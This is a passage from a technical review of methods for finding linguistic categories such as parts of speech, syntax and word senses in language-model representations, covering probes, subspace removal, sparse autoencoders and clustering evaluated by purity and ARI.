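With few enough words, even randomly labelled categories form perfect clusters along some direction. By Cover's counting theorem, a flat boundary can fit any labelling of 769 words in general position in 768 dimensions. There is also a direction along which each category projects to its own single point.

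Distances measured in the whole space can fail to show an arrangement that the model uses, and a subspace fitted to labels can show an arrangement that the fitting produced. A claim about a subspace therefore needs evidence beyond the fit itself.

### A few large dimensions

One can also change the metric without using labels. The usual reason is that a few entries of a vector may be much larger than the rest. Suppose 767 entries vary independently around 0 with a variance of 1, and the remaining entry is 50 for every word. Two unrelated words then have a cosine similarity of about 2,500 / (2,500 + 767) = 0.77, almost all of it due to that entry.

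A large entry that varies can also reverse a ranking. Here are two nouns and two verbs in four dimensions, before and after standardising, which subtracts each entry's average over the sample and divides by its standard deviation:

| Word | Original vector | Standardised vector |
|---|---|---|
| *bat* | (10, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| *barn* | (2, 1, 1, 1) | (−1, 1, 1, 1) |
| *slept* | (10, −1, −1, −1) | (1, −1, −1, −1) |
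| *flew* | (2, −1, −1, −1) | (−1, −1, −1, −1) |

In the original space, *bat* is closer to the verb *slept* (cosine 0.94, distance 3.5) than to the noun *barn* (cosine 0.86, distance 8). After standardisation, *bat* is closer to *barn*, both by cosine similarity (0.5, compared with −0.5 for *slept*) and by Euclidean distance.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found in *All Bark and No Bite* that a few "rogue" dimensions, often just one to three, dominated similarity measures in models of the BERT and GPT-2 generation. These were not the dimensions that mattered most to the models' behaviour. Standardising the representations corrected for their dominance.

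Later work suggests that these dimensions are more than a nuisance. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff, in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task Specific Knowledge*, found that they persist through fine-tuning and that a single one can be enough to complete a task with few errors. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, found them in the last layers of many modern language models and traced them to the models' tendency to predict frequent words. If these dimensions dominate a distance measured in the last layer, that distance may therefore reflect word frequency more than grammar.

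Standardising also affects the comparison, because it gives every entry the same average influence on squared distances, including entries that contain only noise. In the earlier noun–verb example, it would undo the stretching of the first entry and mix the neighbourhoods again. Because it works entry by entry, it can also leave in place a dominant direction spread over many entries. It is safest to report results with and without standardising and to treat any disagreement as a finding about a few dimensions.

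### Comparing two sets of distances

Representational similarity analysis compares the distances between items in one system with the distances between the same items in another. For N words, it can correlate the N(N − 1)/2 distances between their vectors with the distances a theory predicts for the same pairs. *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations* (Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues, 2024) traces the underlying idea to a 1970 paper by Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman. The method needs no shared coordinates, so it can compare a model with a brain, or a layer with a grammar. Zhou and Srikumar did much the same when they correlated the distances between categories before and after fine-tuning.

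Suppose the theory sets the distance between two words at 0 if they belong to the same category and 1 otherwise. Across the six pairs formed by the four words above, the correlation between these distances and the Euclidean distances is −0.39 for the original vectors and 0.97 for the standardised ones. So the same words and theory can lead to opposite conclusions, depending on how much weight one vector entry has in the Euclidean distance.

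Simple representational similarity analysis fits no weights, so the reply above doesn't apply to it, but the original objection does. Two groups of methods add learned weights, one to transform the model's vectors and the other to set how much each linguistic feature counts.

### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, introduced in 2019, belongs to the first group. It looks for a linear map under which distances between a sentence's words match their distances in its dependency tree, meaning the number of links between them. If h_i and h_j are the vectors of two words and d_ij is their distance in the tree, the probe finds the table B that minimises

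the sum over all pairs of | |(h_i − h_j)B|² − d_ij |

Squared distance suits trees because it adds up along perpendicular steps. In *A small bat slept in the barn*, if *slept* is at the origin and each link is a step of length 1 perpendicular to all the others, then *bat* is one step from *slept* and *small* is one step beyond *bat*. *Barn* is also one step from *slept*, and *in* is one step beyond *barn*. Getting from *small* to *in* takes four perpendicular steps, so their squared distance is 4, the same as the number of links between them, while their ordinary distance is 2.

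*Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues, 2026) extended the probe to any structure that can be written as a table of distances. For speech sounds, the target distance was the number of articulatory features that two vowels do not share. For word meaning, it was the number of links between two nouns in WordNet, a database that connects each noun sense to more general ones, such as *cat* to *animal*. The word-meaning test used only nouns, because a probe could score well on a mixed list just by separating nouns from verbs.

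They mapped the vectors to 200 dimensions and scored the result by Spearman correlation, which compares the order of two sets of distances. The best layers gave these scores:

| Structure | Wav2Vec 2.0 (speech) | Pythia-1.4B (text) | Llama-2-13B (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel articulation | 0.75 | | |
| Noun meaning | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Dependency tree | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

For vowels, an untrained network scored only 0.2, and models trained on French, music or environmental sounds did worse than English models of the same size. This is good evidence that the vowel result comes from training on English speech rather than from the probe.

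The meaning scores for speech are less convincing, because models trained on music or environmental sounds scored in the same range as those trained on English. WordNet places *dog* near *hunting dog*, and the two also sound alike, so a probe can predict some of the distances from sound alone. Text models can also use the shared word, but their higher scores suggest that they encode more than word overlap.

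Orhan and colleagues also applied the probe to versions of the models saved during training. In a speech model, vowel structure emerged gradually, after about a billion spoken words including repetitions, whereas a child hears roughly ten million in the first year. In the text models, the score for syntax soon stopped improving as the models grew, but the score for noun meaning kept rising until about 7 billion parameters.

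The probe is large, with 153,600 weights when it maps 768-dimensional vectors to 200 dimensions. But the same map has to work for every sentence, including those outside the training set, so it can't learn each tree separately. The syntax scores are therefore good evidence that some linear projection of the space arranges words by their place in the tree, but they don't show that a word's neighbours in the full space are its neighbours in the tree.

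### Weights on the linguistic features

Jalouzot and colleagues put the weights on the linguistic side and leave the model's distances alone. Their metric-learning encoding models predict the distance between two sentences from the features on which they differ. In the form they tested,

predicted squared distance = sum of w_f over all features f on which the sentences differ

where no weight w_f may be negative. If tense has a weight of 1 and clause type a weight of 5, *He smiles* and *He smiled* should have a squared distance of 1, and *He smiles* and *Who smiled?* a squared distance of 6. To measure a feature's importance, Jalouzot and colleagues shuffled it while taking its correlations with the other features into account, and recorded how much worse the predictions became. Like reverse predictivity, this goes from the categories to the vectors.

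They used four sets of artificial sentences and represented each sentence by the vector of BERT's special sentence token. In the set of short sentences, clause type had the largest effect on distances between sentences at every layer, followed by subject type (*he* or *the boy*) and tense. Subject person (*he* or *I*) had no significant effect until layer 7. Yet a linear classifier could decode all four features perfectly at every layer, including the early layers where subject person had no detectable effect on distances.

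In the sentences with relative clauses, the importance of attachment site (whether the clause modifies the subject or the object) changed by three orders of magnitude around layer 5, while decoding was again perfect throughout. At layer 7, a two-dimensional map showed nested clusters, divided first by whether the subject was singular or plural, then by attachment site, then by verb.

The order of the features in the short sentences was the same in 25 more BERT models trained from different random starting weights, while untrained models showed almost no change from layer to layer. This is some of the clearest evidence that a feature can be decoded from a language model's representation space without organising its geometry. However, the sentences came from templates with a small vocabulary, so differences in wording added little to the distances between them. In ordinary text, grammatical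 features would probably account for much less of the distance between sentences.

### Small subspaces and their removal

Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, asked how small a subspace can be while still containing a category. They trained a linear projection to d dimensions together with a small neural network that predicts the category from the projected vectors, then looked for the smallest d that brought accuracy within five points of the best. As a control, they used Hewitt and Liang's random tags for words, and random labels for pairs of words. For BERT-base, the dimensions needed and the accuracy reached were:

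| Layer | Part of speech (45 tags) | Random tags | Dependency relation (45 labels) | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 (81%) | 26 (77%) | 6 (83%) | 256 (47%) |
| 1 | 5 (84%) | 128 (80%) | 6 (88%) | 256 (43%) |
| 4 | 6 (88%) | 128 (80%) | 5 (90%) | 256 (38%) |
| 8 | 7 (88%) | 256 (75%) | 5 (90%) | 64 (25%) |
| 12 | 10 (85%) | 256 (68%) | 6 (88%) | 24 (20%) |

Hernandez and Andreas tried only successive doublings above 32 dimensions, so the large values are approximate. The contrast between real and random tags is still clear for parts of speech. To predict random tags, a probe has to tell thousands of words apart, which takes many dimensions. If real tags need only a handful, words with the same tag must have something in common that the projection can isolate.

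The contrast disappeared in a third task, predicting which word another word depends on. In BERT this task took 13 to 20 dimensions, while its control took 7 to 12. Hernandez and Andreas suspect the control was too easy, since it had only three possible labels. A low number of dimensions is therefore informative only when compared with a control of similar difficulty.

The subspaces are not sets of individual vector entries. When Hernandez and Andreas deleted entries one at a time, always removing the one that reduced accuracy least, they had to keep more than half of the 768 to stay within five points of the best accuracy. In some layers, they found smaller subspaces within the part-of-speech subspace, about half its size, that were enough to tell kinds of noun or verb apart.

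They then tested whether BERT uses these directions. From the last layer they removed either a four-dimensional subspace that distinguishes kinds of noun, such as singular and plural, or a three-dimensional one that distinguishes kinds of verb. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace, the operation is

h → h − UUᵀh

BERT had to fill a gap in sentences such as *The author that the senators hurt is okay*, where the nearest noun disagrees in number with the verb. Removing the noun subspace reduced BERT's preference for the correct noun form but had little effect on its choice of verb form. Removing the verb subspace mainly affected the verb form instead. BERT still predicted nouns in the subject's place after the noun subspace was removed, and their total probability fell only from 0.85 to 0.82.

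Each removal serves as a control for the other, so the results are good evidence that BERT's output depends on these few directions. They concern only the last layer, and they don't show how much of the distance between words the directions account for.

### Removing syntactic and semantic averages

*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) finds directions by averaging sentence vectors instead of training a projection. The researchers collected about 2,000 short English sentences covering 96 sequences of part-of-speech tags. Sentences with the same sequence, such as *The weary traveler stopped at an inn* and *A clever fox hid behind a bush*, are called "syntax twins". Averaging their vectors should keep what the sentences share and blur their meanings. To get a meaning vector, the researchers averaged the vectors of a sentence's translations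 into six languages.

Acevedo and colleagues first tested whether sentences that are neighbours in the whole space of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, have twins that are also neighbours. Their score, based on information imbalance in both directions, is 0 for unrelated arrangements and 1 for identical nearest neighbours. When they joined the vectors of the last six tokens end to end, the score stayed above 0.7 at every layer. Twins shared only about a tenth of their words, so repeated words are unlikely to explain this. The result is strong evidence that grammatical form affects neighbourhoods in the whole space, though they measured it after clipping extreme entries and scaling all vectors to the same length.

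They then removed from each sentence vector X its component along the average S of its twins:

X → X − (X·S / |S|²) S

This lowered the score considerably. They also tested a linear classifier of the 96 tag sequences, and a search for each sentence's paraphrase among its three closest candidates:

| Component removed | Tag sequence correct | Paraphrase in top three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.85 |
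| Meaning average | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Syntax average | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Another sentence's meaning average | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Another tag sequence's average | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The experiment's design partly explains the fall in accuracy to 0.10. Acevedo and colleagues trained the classifier on intact vectors, then tested it on vectors from which they had removed the component typical of each vector's own category. A classifier that relies on that component is bound to fail, even if other signs of the category remain. A new classifier trained on the altered vectors might recover much of the accuracy, possibly by detecting which component is missing.

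The comparison between grammar and meaning is more secure. Removing the meaning average did not affect the classification of tag sequences, and removing the syntax average slightly improved the paraphrase search. The separation is incomplete, because removing the syntax average lowered the neighbourhood score for paraphrases more than removing an unrelated average did.

The syntax and meaning components together accounted for at most about 40% of the vectors' squared length after the overall average was subtracted. Acevedo and colleagues did not alter the vectors while the model was generating text, so the experiment does not show whether the model uses these directions.

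### Sparse features for parts of speech

A sparse autoencoder finds candidate directions without using linguistic labels. It is a small network trained to reproduce a model's vectors through a much longer list of numbers, almost all of which must be zero for any given token. If z_1, z_2, … are the numbers in the list, then

h ≈ b + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + …

where b is a constant vector and d_1, d_2, … are directions learned in training. Each z is a feature, and it is active when it isn't zero. The hope is that each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise.

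Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, tested this hope on parts of speech. They used an existing autoencoder that expands the 4,096 numbers of a LLaMA-3-8B vector into 131,072 features, and applied it mainly to layer 30, near the output. For each of the 17 tags they trained a linear classifier and ranked the features by how strongly they favoured the tag. Coverage measures how many of the tag's words the first k features reach:

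coverage(k) = share of the tag's tokens on which at least one of the top k features is active

The size of a tag's group is the smallest k for which coverage reaches 95%. The counts below follow from percentages that Bondielli and colleagues report:

| Tag | Features | Tag | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating conjunction | 4 | Auxiliary verb | 28 |
| Punctuation | 7 | Noun | 34 |
| Particle | 8 | Interjection | 38 |
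| Determiner | 11 | Verb | 52 |
| Numeral | 12 | Proper noun | 60 |
| Adposition | 16 | Adverb | 72 |
| Subordinating conjunction | 17 | Adjective | 81 |
| Pronoun | 20 | Other | 82 |
| Symbol | 26 | | |

Each tag is associated with a group of features rather than a single one. The groups contain 498 different features, 12% of which belong to more than one group. A classifier using only these features was 87% accurate across the 17 tags. When Bondielli and colleagues replaced all 498 with random features, accuracy fell to 24%.

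A small group of features need not mean that the model has a compact representation of the category. English has few coordinating conjunctions, so four features that each detect one word could cover them. Bondielli and colleagues make the same point and interpret the feature counts mainly as a sign of how varied a tag's words are.

Features that are active on everything also score well on coverage. On unseen text, most groups were still active on about 95% of the words in their own category, but they were active on many other words too. The published scores imply that a noun activates about 2.8 of the 17 groups on average, and an interjection almost ten. Some overlaps are grammatical, such as those between adjectives and nouns. Others come from words with several uses, such as *after*, or from features that respond to the first token of a sentence whatever its category.

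The classifier was 54% accurate on random tags like Hewitt and Liang's, compared with 88% on the real ones. (The text gives the macro F1 for the real tags as 0.97, but the table gives 0.78.) Bondielli and colleagues conclude that word identity plays a minor role. That seems too strong, because a classifier using LLaMA's context-free token embeddings was also 88% accurate. Most of the information the features carry about parts of speech could therefore come from word identity. The study found features that predict grammatical categories, but it included no causal test, so it doesn't show that LLaMA uses them as such.

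### When a subspace finding is more than decoding

Four kinds of evidence can answer the charge that a subspace is only a probe under another name.

Finding that a probe needs few dimensions is informative only when there are many categories. Whatever the model, a linear probe never needs more than one dimension for two categories, or more than 44 for 45 tags. The 4 to 10 dimensions that Hernandez and Andreas found are well below 44, although their probe network could draw curved boundaries.

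Transfer rules out a subspace that fits only its training examples. New sentences made of familiar words are a weak test, because the lexical identity confound applies to them too. Unseen words, or unseen conditions as in cross-condition generalisation, are a stronger test. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) trained maps from a thing to its category, such as from a city to its country, on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania, then tested them on places in Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, their method chose the right category for 68% of places on average, using 150 to 250 dimensions out of several thousand. Different kinds of things, such as places and people, tended to occupy different subspaces.

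A subspace's share of the variance indicates how much it affects distances in the full space. Three of BERT's 768 directions could contain a thousandth of the variance or a third of it, and only in the second case would they have much influence on a word's neighbours. Acevedo and colleagues' 40% figure is useful for this reason, even though it combines grammar with meaning.

A causal effect shows that the model's computation depends on the directions. Sakata and colleagues subtracted the direction for "part of France" from the vectors for *Paris*, added the one for "part of Germany", and counted the edit as a success if Germany became more likely than France to come next. Across five kinds of hierarchy, between 35% and 67% of edits succeeded in Llama 3.1 8B. Edits that used directions from an ordinary linear classifier succeeded less often in every case, between 20% and 58% of the time. A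 direction that decodes a category is therefore not necessarily the one that most affects how the model uses that category.

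## Clusters found without linguistic labels

Most of the tests so far start with a category that annotators have defined and measure how well the vectors fit it. In clustering, an algorithm first groups the vectors by distance or density, and researchers then compare the groups with linguistic categories. If nouns and verbs form separate groups, the separation can't come from a classifier that learned to distinguish them.

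### Clustering algorithms

K-means divides points into a chosen number of clusters, K. It starts with K provisional centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. This reduces the total squared distance between points and their assigned centres, so k-means favours compact clusters with flat boundaries. Different starting centres can give different results.

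Agglomerative clustering starts with every point in its own cluster and repeatedly merges two clusters, as DirectProbe does, but without labels to block merges. Under Ward's criterion, the next merge is the one that adds least to the total squared distance between points and their cluster's average. For clusters A and B with n_A and n_B points, the increase is

n_A n_B / (n_A + n_B) × |average of A − average of B|²

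The merges form a tree, which a researcher can cut at any number of clusters.

Density-based clustering treats each local peak in the density of points as the core of a cluster. Every other point joins the cluster of the nearest point of higher density. Two clusters merge if the dip between their peaks is shallow enough to have arisen by chance in sampling. The number of clusters therefore depends on the data and on the threshold for merging, and clusters can have any shape.

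The choice of algorithm can determine the result. In the earlier example, 100 nouns and 100 verbs lie in two long parallel rows, which a flat boundary separates perfectly. K-means with two clusters cuts both rows in half, because that minimises the squared distances between the words and their cluster centres, so each cluster gets 50 nouns and 50 verbs.

### Purity and the adjusted Rand index

Cluster purity is the share of tokens that belong to the most common category in their cluster. The table groups ten tokens in four ways, each of which splits clusters from the previous one:

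| Token | Category | 2 clusters | 3 clusters | 4 clusters | 10 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *bat* | noun | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *owl* | noun | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| *moth* | noun | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| *slept* | verb | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| *flew* | verb | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| *barn* | noun | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| *roof* | noun | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| *beam* | noun | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| *creaked* | verb | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
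| *leaked* | verb | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Purity | | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ARI | | −0.12 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The two-cluster grouping follows topic, with animals in one cluster and buildings in the other. Both clusters contain three nouns and two verbs, so purity is 6/10. Splitting a cluster never lowers purity, and purity is always 1 when every token has its own cluster. If the tokens are half nouns and half verbs, the expected purity of even random clusters rises from about 0.54 for clusters of 100 tokens to 0.62 for clusters of ten and 0.75 for pairs.

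The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for this by counting pairs of tokens. Let s be the number of pairs that share both a cluster and a category, a the number that share a category, b the number that share a cluster, and t the number of all pairs. Then

expected s = a × b / t

ARI = (s − expected s) / ((a + b)/2 − expected s)

With four clusters, s = 8, a = 21, b = 8 and t = 45. The expected value is 3.73, so the ARI is (8 − 3.73) / (14.5 − 3.73) = 0.40. Every cluster is pure, but the ARI is well below 1 because the nouns and the verbs are each split between two clusters. One would therefore expect high purity and a low ARI if the clusters were finer than the categories.

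### Categories from a yes-or-no task

Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, developed a method that uses some supervision but withholds the categories of interest. In latent subclass learning, a classifier learns only a yes-or-no task, such as whether a phrase is a named entity (a person, date, organisation and so on). It computes 32 scores for each phrase, one for each of 32 unnamed classes, and combines them:

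S = exp(score 1) + … + exp(score 32)

probability of "yes" = S / (1 + S)

A high score for any one class is enough for a "yes". The class with the highest score becomes the phrase's cluster. Two extra training terms reward the classifier for using many classes overall and for clearly choosing one class for each phrase. Without them, the classifier could put every phrase in the same class.

Michael and colleagues compared the classes with annotators' labels by a measure called B-cubed. For each item, precision is the share of its cluster that has its label, and recall is the share of its label that is in its cluster. Both are averaged over items, and F1 combines them. As a baseline, they used BERT's token embeddings, which contain no context:

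| Labels | Token embeddings | ELMo | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Dependency relations | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Phrase types | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Semantic roles | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The baseline's F1 for phrase types is misleading because its classifier put most phrases in one class, which gives high recall (0.80) without distinguishing much. A separate measure, corrected for chance, showed almost no relation between the baseline's classes and the annotators' labels.

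Some categories emerged clearly. ELMo's classes matched the label for people with an F1 of 0.81, and BERT's matched dates with 0.70. Laws, languages and events scored 0.03 or less in both models. Both models' classes separated small numbers, up to roughly seven, from larger ones, rather than ordinal numbers (*third*) from cardinal ones (*three*) as the annotators did. The main semantic roles, such as the doer of an action, were split among many classes.

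A probe trained on the full labels reached an F1 of 0.87 for named entities and 0.84 for dependency relations from the same BERT-large vectors. Dependency relations were easy to decode, but they mostly did not emerge when the task was only to tell linked words from unlinked ones. Michael and colleagues say their test has high specificity but low power, so it gives strong evidence for the categories it finds but may miss others that are present.

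The labels did have some influence, because Michael and colleagues set the strength of the two extra training terms partly by how well the resulting classes agreed with the full labels for named entities and dependencies. The first term also rewards splitting examples into more classes, so the number of classes means little by itself. On a task where all positive examples had the same label, the contextual models still produced the equivalent of about 14 to 16 equally common classes.

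### Deep clustering for syntax

Gupta, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Clustering of Text Representations for Supervision-Free Probing of Syntax*, clustered about a million words of newspaper text that annotators had tagged with 45 parts of speech. They averaged each word's vectors over the layers of multilingual BERT and set the number of clusters to 45. Their main score was many-to-one accuracy, also called purity, which is the share of words whose tag is the most common one in their cluster.

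Plain k-means scored 72.4%. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the vectors have too many dimensions for k-means to work well. K-means also groups vectors mainly along the directions that contribute most to squared distance, which need not be the grammatical ones. Michael and colleagues similarly say that clusters tend to reflect the directions of greatest variance, which often correspond to word form or word sense.

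Gupta and colleagues therefore learned a smaller space in which to cluster, in a method called SyntDEC:

1. An autoencoder compresses each vector to a shorter one and reconstructs the original from it.
2. K-means on the short vectors supplies starting centres.
3. Each word gets a probability for every cluster, proportional to 1/(1 + squared distance to its centre).
4. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them gives more decisive targets. For two equally large clusters, 0.8 and 0.2 become about 0.94 and 0.06.
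5. Training moves the short vectors and the centres towards these targets, and the cycle repeats.

The autoencoder raised accuracy to 75.3%, and the full method raised it to 77.6%. Neither step used the tags, so plain k-means had missed some of the grammatical grouping available in the vectors. But the fifth step is designed to pull words towards centres, so tight clusters in the learned space are not evidence of tight clusters in BERT.

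A score of 77.6% also doesn't require contextual vectors, since an older method that gives every occurrence of a word the same tag scored 80.2% on this text. Results across languages are harder to explain by individual words. With 12 broader tags, SyntDEC averaged 75.7% over ten languages when it learned clusters separately for each language, and 73.9% when it used clusters learned from English for all ten.

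Gupta and colleagues also compared the layers of English BERT. A supervised probe identified parts of speech about equally well at every layer, while SyntDEC worked best in the middle layers and worse near the top. As in the image networks that Doimo studied, categories can remain decodable in layers where clusters no longer match them closely.

### A thousand clusters in BERT

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) took about 210,000 word occurrences from news sentences, after removing grammatical words such as *the*, words that occurred only once, and very frequent words. They then applied Ward's method to the vectors of each BERT layer, stopping at 1,000 clusters, many more than there are parts of speech. A cluster matched a category if at least 90% of its tokens had that category's label.

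In the last layer, 30% of the clusters matched a part-of-speech tag and 23% matched a pattern of capital letters. Semantic tags matched 10% of the clusters, and grammatical categories from two other schemes matched 8.7% and 6.3%. Chance can't explain the result for parts of speech, because even if half of the words were nouns, a random group of 20 different words would be at least 90% nouns only about 0.02% of the time.

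However, a BERT-based classifier assigned the tags, rather than human annotators. If the classifier makes systematic errors on words that BERT represents similarly, the clusters can look more consistent than they are.

Three human annotators judged 279 of the clusters and found 243 (87%) meaningful. They gave the clusters 174 different labels, of which 152 were semantic and only one was syntactic. One cluster contained decimal numbers used as percentages, and its closest neighbour in the merge tree contained decimals used for sums of money. Both kinds of number have the same tag, the one for cardinal numbers. But Dalvi and colleagues counted a cluster as meaningful if its words shared any recognisable property, so the 87% does not measure grammatical organisation.

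Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, extended the method to seven models. Averaged over layers, between 43.6% and 72.4% of a model's clusters matched at least one category, but the categories included shared letter sequences and capitalisation. The multilingual models, XLM-R and multilingual BERT, had the two highest totals. Sajjad and colleagues suggest that training on many languages makes a model learn more linguistic properties. They attribute the larger number of clusters matching letter sequences in these models to their tokenizers, which split words into more and shorter pieces. Part-of-speech tags matched about a quarter of the clusters in multilingual BERT, the highest share of any model. In general, spelling and dictionary meaning dominated the lower layers, and grammatical categories matched best in the middle and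 upper ones.

*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* reports much higher percentages of last-layer clusters that match a part of speech, at 87% in BERT, 83% in RoBERTa and 86% in XLM-R. The remaining clusters included mixtures such as *Sweden* and *Swedish*, which share a subject but not a tag. Percentages from different studies are comparable only if the models had the same training, because fine-tuning on tags can draw words with the same tag together.

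### Density peaks in larger models

*The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) applies density-based clustering to open models of up to 70 billion parameters. It clusters the vectors of each prompt's last token, using 9,181 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from anatomy to world religions. It then compares the clusters with the subjects and with the answer letters A to D. Neither is a linguistic category, but the study shows how the method behaves on decoder models.

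In the early layers of Llama 3 8B, the adjusted Rand index between the clusters and the questions' subjects reached 0.82 when the prompt contained five worked examples, compared with less than 0.27 without examples. At the best layer, more than 80% of the questions in 75 of the 77 clusters came from a single subject. Related subjects, such as physics and chemistry, were also close together in the tree of clusters.

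The examples may account for some of this clustering. Doimo and colleagues drew them from a set with only five questions per subject. If the examples matched the subject of the question, as is usual for this test, every five-example prompt on anatomy contained the same five anatomy questions. The last token's vector can reflect that shared text, so the prompts could cluster by subject even if the model had extracted nothing from the final question.

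In the later layers of Llama 3 8B, the ARI between clusters and answer letters rose to about 0.25 after fine-tuning but stayed below 0.05 with prompt examples, although both versions answered about 65% of questions correctly. Doimo and colleagues explain that answers can be linearly separable without forming separate density peaks, because many vectors may lie on the correct side of the boundary but close to it. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both versions formed clusters that followed the answers.

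The threshold for merging peaks, Z, matters more when the clusters are weak. These are the results for one layer of Llama 3 8B in each condition:

| Z | Clusters, no examples | ARI with subjects | Clusters, five examples | ARI with subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 0.28 | 110 | 0.72 |
| 1.6 (used in the study) | 34 | 0.15 | 77 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 13 | 0.02 | 57 | 0.81 |

The method also requires an estimate of the intrinsic dimension, d. It computes density from the distance r to a point's 16th nearest neighbour, and the logarithm of that density varies as −d × log r. A higher estimate of d therefore makes the dips between peaks appear deeper, so the method keeps more peaks as separate clusters. The doubts about such estimates therefore also apply to the number of clusters.

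Research on open models has continued on a larger scale. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) used k-means to divide 3,894,453 token vectors from 3,000 documents into 64 clusters, which were organised into 12 broader groups. A prompted language model then named each cluster and group from examples. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) uses a similar naming step, and its prompt for late layers gives heavy weight to the tokens the model is about to predict. These names describe the clusters but, unlike purity and the ARI, don't measure how closely the clusters match an annotation scheme.

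### What the analyst chooses

None of these methods is completely free of supervision:

| Method | Use of linguistic knowledge before the comparison | Number of clusters | Test of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent subclass learning | yes-or-no labels, and full labels to choose settings | at most 32 | B-cubed |
| Deep clustering | number of tags, and choice of layers by results on the task | equal to the number of tags | purity |
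| Latent-concept discovery | removal of grammatical words in the BERT study | 1,000 | 90% of a cluster's tokens |
| Density peaks | none | depends on Z and estimated dimension | ARI |

Density-based clustering leaves the least room for linguistic choices, although its settings still matter. Latent subclass learning uses the most supervision, but its yes-or-no task directs the search to distinctions that general clustering might miss. Dalvi and colleagues chose 1,000 clusters to avoid very large and very small ones, after two standard methods for choosing the number gave unreliable results. Sajjad and colleagues report consistent results with other numbers of clusters. The 90% rule is also a choice, and under it a cluster in which 89% of the tokens are nouns does not count as a match.

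Deep clustering also changes the space, so its result is evidence about what a learned projection can bring out. The earlier reservations about subspaces apply here, although the projection never uses the tags directly.

### Two readings of a partial match

Only 30% of BERT's clusters match a part-of-speech tag, possibly because the model has finer or different categories. The clusters of percentages and money are finer than the tag for numbers. Other clusters cut across tags, such as one Sajjad and colleagues found of verbs with related meanings in the past tense, the present tense and the *-ing* form. When Dalvi and colleagues merged the tags into nine broader ones, the share of matching clusters rose to 50%. Merging tags can't lower this share, but clusters of randomly mixed words would rarely have reached the 90% agreement needed for a match, even with broad tags.

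The other explanation is that the clustering missed categories that do organise the space. Each word belongs to only one cluster, but it can be a plural, a noun and the name of an animal at the same time. If one set of directions arranges words by topic and another by grammar, the clusters will mostly follow the set with more variance. The improvement from k-means to SyntDEC supports this explanation. The dependency relations that a supervised probe decoded but latent subclass learning mostly missed also support it, but more weakly, because decoding the relations doesn't show that they organise distances at all.

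The first explanation is well supported for the one-fifth of BERT's clusters that match a broad tag but not a narrow one. The evidence is less clear for the half that match neither. Sajjad and colleagues report that combinations of three predefined categories can account for most unmatched clusters. But with hundreds of categories to choose from, many groups of words will fit some combination of three. A better test would be to repeat the clustering with another algorithm and another sample of words. A category should reappear if it belongs to the model and doesn't just depend on one way of dividing the space.

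## How clusters are misread as linguistic

A cluster that reappears with another algorithm and another sample is a stable feature of the vectors, but it may be unrelated to the category it seems to match. For example, the occurrences of a single word may form clusters that seem to match its senses. Differences between words can't produce these clusters, but differences in how the word is written can.

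### Word senses and spelling

In *Explaining and Improving BERT Performance on Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, Laicher, Kurtyigit and colleagues (2021) clustered the occurrences of individual words in English and German sentences from two periods to find out whether the words' meanings had changed. Annotators had judged how closely pairs of uses were related in meaning, and their judgements determined each word's senses. *Plane*, for example, can mean an aircraft or a flat surface.

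Laicher and colleagues grouped BERT's vectors by Ward's method and used the adjusted Rand index (ARI) to compare the clusters with the annotated senses. They also compared the same clusters with the word's written form, such as *plane* or *planes*. They then replaced each occurrence of the word with its lemma (its dictionary form), left the rest of the sentence alone, and repeated the analysis:

| Language and layers | Form, original text | Sense, original text | Form, word lemmatised | Sense, word lemmatised |
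|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, 1 | 0.907 | 0.022 | 0.014 | 0.045 |
| English, 6 and 7 | 0.572 | 0.119 | 0.028 | 0.145 |
| English, 12 | 0.389 | 0.116 | 0.077 | 0.158 |
| German, 1 | 0.706 | 0.033 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| German, 6 and 7 | 0.503 | 0.101 | 0.050 | 0.152 |
| German, 12 | 0.439 | 0.119 | 0.150 | 0.161 |

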